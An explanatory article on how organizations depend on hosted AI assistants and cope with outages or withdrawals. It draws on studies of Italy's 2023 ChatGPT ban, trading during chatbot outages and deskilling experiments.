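# Organizational Resilience When AI Assistants Fail or Must Be Withdrawn

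## How organizations depend on AI assistants and how they can lose them

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a product built on a large AI model that answers questions, writes, codes or carries out tasks for staff. An organization that uses one usually has no copy of the model, which runs on computers that another company controls. Staff reach it over the internet, and it can stop working for reasons unrelated to the customer. Organizational resilience here means keeping necessary work going at a tolerable level when the assistant stops, and then recovering.

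Many US businesses use AI, but it takes up a small share of total work hours. In the two weeks to October 4, 2026, 24.6% of US businesses used AI in at least one business function, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six rounds of the same survey, as calculated by the software developer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports from a national survey that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for work in May 2026, but that it took up only 6.3% of all work hours. Individual workplaces can differ widely from this average. For example, a claims department might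 use a model for most of its work while a nearby warehouse uses none.

### From the provider to the desk

A hosted model reaches an employee through a chain of companies. The provider sells access to the model and runs it in data centers, many of which belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The customer often buys the model as part of another company's application, such as a claims system or a help-desk program, which sends requests to the model and displays the responses. The customer then adds prompts, which are standing written instructions for the model, and connections that let the model use the firm's files and databases. The staff also form habits as they learn which jobs to hand over and how far to trust the results.

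The customer may have a contract with only one company in this chain, and that company may control very little of it. The lawyers Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), writing about AI companies in bankruptcy, describe some sellers of AI products who own their adjustments to a model but not the model itself, and others who have only a limited license to send it requests. These sellers can provide the service they promised only while they have access to the model.

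A firm can depend on fewer outside companies by downloading a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running it on its own machines. No provider can then switch the model off remotely, but the firm becomes responsible for keeping it running.

### How dependence builds up

Dependence is how much of an organization's necessary work would stop or get worse if the model were gone. It tends to build in layers, which an imaginary claims office at a car insurer can illustrate. Insurance is a reasonable example because 33.9% of US finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

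At first the help is optional. A claims handler pastes notes from a phone call into an assistant and gets back a draft letter. If the assistant is down, the handler writes the letter without it. Management may not know that staff use the tool. After ChatGPT failed for many hours in June 2025, the chief executive of an AI customer-service company estimated that about 70% of the affected users were on the free consumer version, often without their employer's knowledge. Manraj (2025) quotes the estimate in *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* but gives no method for it. Whatever the exact share, an office can't plan for the loss of a tool it doesn't know it has.

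Then the office rewrites its procedures around one model. Every incoming claim form passes through the model, which picks out the date, place and type of damage and returns them in the exact format that the claims software expects. Staff spend months adjusting the prompts for that model until errors are rare. Another model given the same prompts may format the answer differently or sort hail damage under a different heading, and someone has to catch these differences before the output reaches the claims software.

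The office may go on to use agents, which are AI assistants that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input between them. An agent opens the claim, checks the policy, asks the driver for photographs, compares repair estimates and pays small claims outright. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) distinguishes systems that produce information for a person to review from those with authority to start transactions or change business records. This distinction matters when service is lost as well as when a system makes errors. A drafting tool that stops leaves a letter unwritten, but if an agent stops halfway through 300 claims, staff must first establish which drivers have been asked for photographs and which have been paid.

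The deepest layer of dependence is in the staff. The insurer does not replace people who leave, and new recruits learn to review an agent's decisions but never learn to assess a damaged car from the beginning. This is deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool, though the recruits never developed the skill in the first place. The manual procedure still exists on paper, but hiring and training people who can follow it takes months, so an insurer that reaches this layer can't return to manual assessment during an emergency.

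Most firms are probably far from depending heavily on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of US Census Bureau data from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. However, the number of functions is only a rough guide to how heavily a firm depends on AI. An insurer that uses AI only to process claims would count as a light user, but it could still be unable to pay a claim without it.

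### Keeping up and catching up

Some invented numbers show what the layers do to resilience. Suppose 400 claims arrive at the office each working day. With the assistant the staff can close 440 a day, and without it 250. While the model is gone, unfinished claims pile up at 150 a day. Once it is back, the office has only 40 a day to spare for the pile. In general,

recovery time = L × (a − f) / (c − a),

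where L is the length of the loss, a the rate at which work arrives, f the rate the office can manage without the model, and c its rate with the model back. Here each day of loss costs 150/40, or 3.75, days of catching up. The office works off a two-hour outage within the next working day. A loss of ten working days leaves 1,500 open claims, and clearing them takes 37.5 working days, more than seven weeks.

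In this calculation, deskilling lowers f. If the remaining staff could close only 100 claims a day unaided, the backlog from the same ten-day loss would take 75 working days to clear. If the model never returns, c becomes the number of claims the office can close each day with a replacement. If that number is below 400, the backlog grows for as long as 400 claims keep arriving each day.

Because the definition of resilience says "tolerable", an office can delay some work when the model stops. It can handle injury claims on the day they arrive and leave claims for scratched doors until later. How long those can wait depends on customers, contracts and the law, and an office does better to settle the limit before the model stops.

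### The ways of losing a model

An outage is an unplanned loss of service that the provider is trying to end. A withdrawal is a deliberate decision by a provider, a customer or a government to stop a model from being used, and the customer usually cannot reverse it. The table shows the usual pattern for each kind of loss, though individual cases vary a good deal.

| Cause | Notice | Scope | Length | Does the model return? |
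|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Whatever shares the fault, from one feature to every model a provider runs | Minutes or hours, occasionally more than a day | Almost always |
| Government order | From hours to months | Certain models, one provider, or users in one country | Until the government lifts or changes the order | Uncertain |
| Safety withdrawal | Little or none | Usually one model or feature | Until the provider has a fix, or for good | Sometimes, in altered form |
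| Retirement by the provider | Usually weeks or months | One model; newer ones stay | Permanent | Rarely |
| Contract dispute | Whatever the contract gives, sometimes less | One customer | Until the parties settle, or for good | Only if they settle |
| Provider insolvency | Weeks of uncertainty | Everything the company runs | Until a buyer takes over, or for good | If a buyer keeps it running |

The scope of a withdrawal is hard to predict from its cause. In June 2026, a US export-control directive about access by foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, including Americans. How much notice users get depends partly on how the withdrawal is organized. A phase-out, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, gives users a set period to move to something else. Retirement seems the least disruptive of the six because the provider announces a date and offers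 a newer model, but the claims office must still retest all its prompts by that date, which it has no say in.

Insolvency differs from the other ways of losing an assistant because the service can keep working normally while its future is in doubt. Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters, is a consumer service rather than a workplace tool, but its bankruptcy is a recent example. The company filed for Chapter 11, which lets a US business keep operating under court supervision, in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The same day, the company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was running, paid subscriptions remained active, and they could export their data, but that it would wind the platform down if it received no bid that would keep it going.

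Character.ai took 51 days to name a buyer. On December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its AI models. Existing users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31.

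Weeks like those give a business customer time to copy out its data, test a replacement and read the contract. Character.AI had its own models to sell, but many AI companies do not, as Chafetz and colleagues explain, and a buyer of such a company still needs the model's owner to keep supplying it. This situation may become common. Friesen (2026) reports in *What if the company running your AI gets sold?* that the research firm Gartner expects most specialized AI suppliers not to survive on their own this decade, though many of them may be sold rather than shut down.

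### Retries, fallbacks and shared faults

When a request fails, a program can automatically send it again, waiting longer before each new attempt to avoid flooding a service that is already struggling. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, by a developer writing as tokenmixai (2026), gives a typical version with five attempts and pauses that start at one second and double each time, so the last attempt comes 15 seconds after the first. If the cause is an overloaded server, one of the five will often succeed because the fault has a fair chance of clearing between attempts.

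Retrying a request to a withdrawn model has no chance of success. A firm that starts 1,000 agent tasks a day would send 5,000 futile requests and keep every task waiting before it failed. The program therefore has to distinguish a withdrawn model from a temporary fault. Providers return error codes with failed requests, and tokenmixai recommends retrying on the codes for overload and server faults but giving up at once on those for a missing or suspended model. A "circuit breaker", a rule that stops further requests to the failed model, then sends the work elsewhere. The office should return to the original model only when the provider reports it restored and a test request from the office's own account succeeds. The developer works for a company that sells access to several providers' models through one connection, so it benefits when customers switch between them, but the reasoning about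 retries doesn't depend on that.

A fallback is whatever does the work when the model is unavailable. It may be another model, simpler software or people. Failover means switching work to the fallback, often automatically. An office can have a fallback without failover, for example if a supervisor has to phone retired claims handlers and ask them to come in. Failover can also go unnoticed. If the program does not record which model answered each request, nobody will know why the quality of the office's letters dropped after a switch.

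Moving work from one model to another takes time and money and can reduce quality, and the models' list prices are a poor guide to the total burden. In June 2026, by tokenmixai's estimate, a job with 100,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output (a token is a fragment of a word) cost about $2 on Claude Fable 5 and about $1 on Anthropic's closest substitute. Paying a programmer for two hours to redirect the requests would cost far more than the difference. After the 2025 outage, however, the chief executive whom Manraj quotes argued that users could switch between rival chatbots with hardly any friction. These views can both be right because they describe different layers of dependence. A handler who wants a draft letter can open another website, but an organization can't spend just an afternoon moving a claims procedure that relies on months of adjusted prompts and an agent connected to the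 payment system.

A fallback is also of little use if it fails at the same time as the system it replaces. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several services that people thought were independent. The claims office might buy a second claims tool from a different vendor and find, when the provider goes down, that both vendors send their requests to the same model. The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen examined this danger in a November 2026 report that Business Quarter summarizes. They distinguish dependence on common suppliers from a second danger, in which two systems keep running but make the same mistakes because they rely on similar training data or assumptions. A company cannot detect either danger by counting its suppliers. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not measure how often such failures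 happen or what they cost. It recommends tracing each AI product back to its underlying model, data and infrastructure. Insurers have an additional reason to do this, because a single fault could lead many business customers to file claims at once, possibly while the claims office has also lost its model.

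## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and the effects of chatbot outages

On March 31, 2023, four months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI blocked access to the chatbot for internet users in Italy. It restored access on April 28. People in neighboring countries kept their access, which created a natural experiment. Because an outside event had removed access for some people and not others, researchers could estimate the effect of losing it.

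The ban followed a security fault. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI paused ChatGPT on March 20 after discovering that for nine hours some users had been able to see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then decided that ChatGPT broke Italian and EU privacy law, and on March 30 it ordered a temporary limit on processing the personal data of people in Italy. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply, with a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian internet addresses.

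Italian businesses had no warning of the ban. Once OpenAI and the regulator began talks, most people expected ChatGPT to return, but nobody gave a date. It came back after OpenAI added age checks and let people object to the use of their data in training.

The ban covered ChatGPT but not the technology behind it. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Researchers disagree about whether Italians could use other chatbots during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, and Bertomeu and colleagues also give July for Bard. Most Italians therefore probably had no comparable chatbot they could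 use openly.

### Comparing Italy with its neighbors

Comparing Italian output before and after March 31 would give a misleading answer, because Good Friday fell on April 7 and people work less around Easter. The difference-in-differences method subtracts changes of this kind that other countries shared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average Italian programmer made 20 code changes a week before the ban and 17 during it, while the French average went from 20 to 18. Italian output fell by 3, but French output fell by 2 without any ban. The estimated effect of the ban is the remaining loss of 1 change a week, or 5%. In symbols,

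effect = (I₁ − I₀) − (F₁ − F₀),

where I is average output in Italy, F is average output in the comparison country, and 0 and 1 stand for the periods before and during the ban.

This method works only if output in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the ban. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether output moved in parallel before the ban. They can also repeat the calculation for a date on which nothing happened. A large "effect" on that date would cast doubt on the result.

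The estimate is an average over everyone in the Italian sample, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If one programmer in five used it and the others lost nothing, an average loss of 5% would mean a loss of 25% among the users. None of the studies of the ban's effect on programmers had data on which of them used ChatGPT.

### Three answers about programmers

The studies of programmers all use data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code and where public actions carry a time stamp. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first of these studies, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), on April 20, while the ban was still in force. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

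"Output" in that headline means releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. Such a user had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points. Fewer than 1,000 of the Italians in the sample listed an organization, so the halving amounts to about a dozen fewer releases a day. Total activity on GitHub and two broader measures of coding showed no significant change. A team can postpone a release for a few days while its other work goes on, so the result fits a short delay better than the loss of half of all work.

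In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with one covering 36,358 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. The new paper measured whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, with releases as only one part of the measure. It found no significant overall effect, except that Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", which is a logged bug or request. This decline was concentrated among experienced users, although that estimate is statistically weaker. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

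Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving newer programmers code with errors they could not spot. They cite a study of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also allow that the chatbot may simply have distracted programmers. If bad answers were the cause, the finding reflects the models of early 2023 and would apply poorly to the much more accurate ones programmers use now.

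Bonabi and colleagues reached a different result with 88,022 users and 16 weeks of data. They added up each user's new projects, code changes and proposed changes, and found that output in Italy was 6.4% lower during the ban. They use this loss to measure the value of access to ChatGPT. Novices' output was 15.2% lower and had not fully recovered four weeks after the service returned. More experienced users showed no significant loss of output, but those with intermediate experience took up 15.2% fewer new programming languages during the ban.

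| Study | Users | Compared with | Period | Measure | Result during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days before, two after | Whether a user published a release | About 50% lower among users listing an organization |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before, four after | Whether a user produced anything that day | No overall change; newer users more active |
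| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of contributions each week | 6.4% lower; novices 15.2% lower |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to time, arguing that four days are too few to judge software work, which goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. Their own weekly estimates don't support this very well. If length of exposure were the explanation, the first week of the ban should show little effect, but output was 7.9% lower that week, which contains the same four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Output was close to normal in the second and third weeks and 7.4% lower in the fourth.

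The choice of measure probably matters more. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure gives a day with one code change the same value as a day with 30, whereas a few very active programmers can shift a sum of contributions. This can't be the whole explanation either, because they also tried counts (on a scale that shrinks large numbers) and newer users still did better.

The two papers also define inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, so a programmer with six years on the site could count as less experienced. Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the quarter of users with the shortest time on GitHub. Real beginners may have struggled without ChatGPT while people with a few years' practice worked better without it, but neither paper tests this. Both also use account age as a proxy for skill, though a veteran programmer may have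 joined GitHub late.

A small average loss among programmers as a whole is consistent with both later results. The margin of error around Kreitmeir and Raschky's "no effect" runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, and the margin around Bonabi and colleagues' 6.4% fall runs from about 2% to about 10%. The estimates for newcomers can't be reconciled in this way, and they matter more to an employer deciding who would need help if the tool disappeared.

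### Getting around the ban

Italians quickly looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country so that the user appears to be there. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on April 3, the first working day of the ban, the index of Google searches about VPNs in Italy was 52.2 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points across the week. They also found that use of bridges to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9.4%. Bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder for network filters to identify. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

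Searching for a VPN doesn't mean using one, and nobody knows how many of the searchers were programmers. Still, if people did evade the ban, its measured effect would be smaller than the effect of actually losing ChatGPT. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky also thought that time spent on workarounds explained the brief fall in releases. Bonabi and colleagues tried to deal with evasion by analyzing only the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN yet, and got similar results. But VPN searches surged on the first working day of the ban, so evasion was a problem in the first week too.

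Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks. This probably pushed much of the evasion of the ban onto private devices and home connections. For employers, that is a fallback of a kind, but one they haven't approved and can't supervise. An employee who takes work home to reach a blocked chatbot may also take company data.

### Share prices and analysts

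Investors reacted to the ban too. Bertomeu and colleagues compared industries whose tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up, mainly professional services and information, with less exposed ones. An investor who bought shares in the exposed Italian firms and shorted the less exposed ones would have lost 1.5% within three days of the announcement and 5.48% over the whole ban.

To check whether shares in AI-exposed firms were falling everywhere, the study matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and Britain of similar size, profitability and industry. By this comparison, the ban lowered exposed Italian firms' stock returns by 8.7%. Exposed firms elsewhere outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7% in those weeks, so the estimate combines a shortfall of about 4% within Italy with a gain that the exposed Italian firms missed. Other ways of measuring exposure gave losses of between 6.8% and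 9.2%. Smaller and younger firms lost more than large, established ones, but the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

The 9% is too large to be a measure of the work that firms lost in April 2023. A company valued at 12 times its yearly profit would lose the equivalent of 13 months' profit if its shares fell by 9%, but the chatbot was gone for only four weeks. Investors presumably expected something longer-lasting, such as further restrictions on AI in Italy. The exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues also think this may reflect doubts about regulation. A government order can therefore reduce a firm's value more by changing what investors expect than by interrupting the firm's work.

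Their evidence on financial analysts is closer to everyday office work. Some analysts who follow Italian companies work in Italy and others work abroad, so the researchers could compare analysts with and without legal access to ChatGPT who covered the same firm at the same time. The sample had 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy. During the ban, those in Italy were 10.9% less likely than those abroad to issue a forecast in a given month. In the journal article that followed, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts' use of AI had dropped. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-assisted. None of the programmer studies shows a comparable link between earlier use of the tool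 and lost output.

### What happens to trading when ChatGPT goes down

An outage is much shorter than the Italian ban and usually affects every country at once, so researchers have no unaffected country to use for comparison. Instead, they compare the hours of the outage with similar hours when the service was working. Stock markets suit this approach because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second.

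*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines trading in US shares during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an account from their university, the researchers found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume was roughly 10% below average. It dropped markedly only about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies with fresh news, and larger among professional investors than private ones.

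A ten percent effect is large for a chatbot less than a year old, but the estimate is an average over eight outages. The outages occurred on different days and at different hours, and the researchers checked that no other services had failed at the same times. Even so, one or two unusually quiet afternoons could change the average.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines trading only by retail investors, meaning private individuals, during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same clock time on the five preceding trading days. Retail volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of trades was 6.3% lower, or about 4 fewer in an interval that normally had 65. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded. The estimates are less precise than the data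 set's more than 1.5 million observations suggest, because all of them come from the same 21 outages.

The drop from 10% to 5.6% does not show that investors came to depend less on ChatGPT, because Cheng and colleagues counted professional investors as well. They had no record of individual accounts or of what anyone asked the chatbot. The estimate would also be too small if some investors switched to a rival chatbot.

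The missing trades may not have been a loss to anyone. He found that share prices were 9% less volatile during outages and that trading costs fell slightly, and argues that ChatGPT leads private investors to form similar opinions and so overreact together. Cheng and colleagues, however, find that trading with AI help makes share prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, another working paper on ChatGPT outages, gives evidence that prices absorb information more slowly during outages. All of this work supports the claim that many investors were using ChatGPT, but it does not settle whether they were better off for it. Similarly, a fall in an organization's activity during an outage does not show whether the organization was better off using the assistant.

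Studies of a single provider also can't show how well a rival fills the gap. A March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, which LeCompte describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, can address this. It covers March 2023 to November 2025 and includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of large language model use. The paper separates severe outages at one provider from outages that affect several, and examines how share prices respond to news released during each. If investors simply switch providers, a failure at one should matter much less than a simultaneous failure at several. The paper includes only outages that coincide with news and last beyond the market's close, and it measures daily share returns, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work or hour-long interruptions.

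### From chatbots to coding agents

The Italian results reflect an early and shallow kind of use. A programmer in April 2023 typed a question into ChatGPT, read the answer and copied whatever seemed useful. Copilot could finish a block of code but had no general chat version until that December. If ChatGPT disappeared, the programmer still had the project open and knew the next step. Someone who now hands an agent a whole task may have to work out what it has already changed before continuing by hand. Rival models, though, are far easier to find now than they were in Italy in 2023. The loss from an outage today could therefore be larger or smaller than 6.4%.

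There appears to be no study yet that measures the work lost when coding agents go down. The available evidence is testimony, and the Italian ban is a reason to treat it with caution. Developers complained online during the ban that they had lost "an essential part" of their daily routine, as one writer put it, and some warned that Italian businesses would become less competitive. Bonabi and colleagues later measured an average 6.4% drop in coding activity over that period, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found no significant change in overall output. The complaints may have been accurate for the people who made them, since heavy users are the most likely to complain and an average includes everyone else.

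A founder who says that an outage cut the team's productivity by 90% may be right about one afternoon, but the loss over a longer period can be much smaller. Suppose a team normally finishes 40 tasks a day, 20 of them in the afternoon. Its AI agent fails at noon, and the team finishes only 2 tasks that afternoon, a drop of 90%. The next day the agent is back, and the team finishes 50 tasks by clearing part of the backlog. Over the two days it has completed 72 tasks instead of 80, a loss of 10%. To measure its own overall loss, a company would have to keep counting tasks after the service returned, and preferably compare the affected team with one that used a different provider.

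## Experiments that take AI away from people who have used it

How much work an office gets done while its AI assistant is down depends on what the staff can still do without it. The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic reason to worry about this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where designers automated every task they could and left the rest to people. The operators' main remaining jobs were to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls failed.

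Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching automated controls may handle them like a beginner. The operator also tends to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the early automated plants were relying on staff who had learned on manual controls, and that the next generation would never acquire their skills.

Later research on pilots supports the point about practice. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which rarely practiced flying skills had declined, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures.

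The point about hard cases applies less to an AI outage. When a provider's servers fail, an insurer's pending claims are no harder than they were the day before. Staff need only ordinary skill, but they need it for all the work at once. Researchers can test whether people keep that skill by giving them AI, taking it away, and comparing their work with that of people who never had AI.

### Fractions and reading questions

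Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments of this kind with 1,222 US adults. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, which began with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and progressed to ones with three steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

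| Experiment | People analyzed | Problems before and after removal | Correct after removal (AI group / control) | Skipped after removal (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 12, then 3 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, revised design | 585 | 11, then 3 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 5, then 3 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test if they had the AI. The analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of the 163 controls, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions from the start than the remaining people in the AI group.

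The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone unaided before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Six points on a three-problem test is about one extra missed problem for every five or six people. The reading experiment used a similar design and found a larger gap, but with far fewer participants.

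In all three experiments, skipped problems account for about half of the shortfall in correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, working alone feels slower and harder than it otherwise would. That may be right, but these participants faced no penalty for skipping. A claims handler can't skip a claim as easily, so the increase in giving up might be smaller at work.

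How people used the AI seems to have mattered too. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had scored about equally on the pretest. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may simply have been more willing to make an effort.

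### An experiment that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults a task closer to office work. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied a short report, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered follow-up questions without the assistant.

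The people who had used AI did no worse on these questions than those who had not. Among participants with less education, the AI group scored 0.171 standard deviations higher, enough to move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 57th percentile. The gain among more educated participants was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is what they tested after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues set new problems, while Cruces and colleagues asked about the problem participants had just worked on, so someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it. The gain came entirely from an open question about the root cause, and the researchers describe it as "carry over" rather than learning. They wrote three versions of the task, set in a cafeteria, a food delivery service and an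 appliance store, but each person saw only one. Asking participants to do a second version without AI would have been much closer to the fraction test.

The control groups also had different chances to learn. In the fraction experiments, controls practiced the tested skill 11 or 12 times and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake. The Argentine controls did a single task and were much less likely than the AI group to find the root cause, which made it easier for the AI group to match them afterwards. Payment may also have mattered, because the Argentine participants could earn up to about $18 for good answers, including answers to the follow-up questions.

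Cruces and colleagues also compared people who had all asked the AI for a lot of help but had spent different amounts of time on the task. Both groups sent equally good replies to the boss, but those who had spent longer scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the follow-up questions. Participants chose how long to spend, so the comparison does not prove that the extra time caused the difference. A manager who saw only the emails could not have told which employees would be able to explain them without the assistant.

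Neither set of experiments measures lasting skill loss, because both tested people within minutes. Trattner distinguishes the immediate effect of taking a tool away from the effect of past use on later ability. Measuring the latter requires a delayed test on new problems. He also points out that doing worse than people who practiced unaided is different from getting worse. An employee who learns a job with AI may learn less than a colleague who learns it without AI, but still become more capable.

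### People who are still learning

The evidence of harm is stronger for learners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A control group practiced with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning.

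On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with GPT Base, the unrestricted version, scored 17% lower than the control group. This harm was largely absent among students who had practiced with GPT Tutor. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Because the researchers assigned the two versions, the experiment is better evidence that the form of help matters than the comparisons in which participants chose how to use the AI.

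*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomized experiment with programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Trattner's summary, those with access to AI showed less mastery of the library when tested, and the effect may have depended on how they used the AI. The sample was small. The participants already knew how to program, so the result suggests that skilled staff can also miss out on learning when a job requires something new.

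Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so the estimate relies on assumptions about how their scores would have changed without it. Karny and colleagues, however, found no loss of skill after people used AI in a decision-making task.

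For an employer, these results apply most directly to recruits who only ever review an agent's decisions. A training program could reduce the risk by having them attempt each assessment before seeing the agent's answer.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can deskill experienced workers comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they worked with the software on some days and without it on others.

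In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less attentive without it.

A before-and-after comparison can't prove this, because other things changed too. The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban could subtract changes that neighboring countries shared, but this study had no comparison clinics that never used AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The new patients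 may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have rushed more, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in the detection rate remained. Age alone could not have caused it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. But the records lacked a reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so it is difficult to rule out other changes in the mix of patients.

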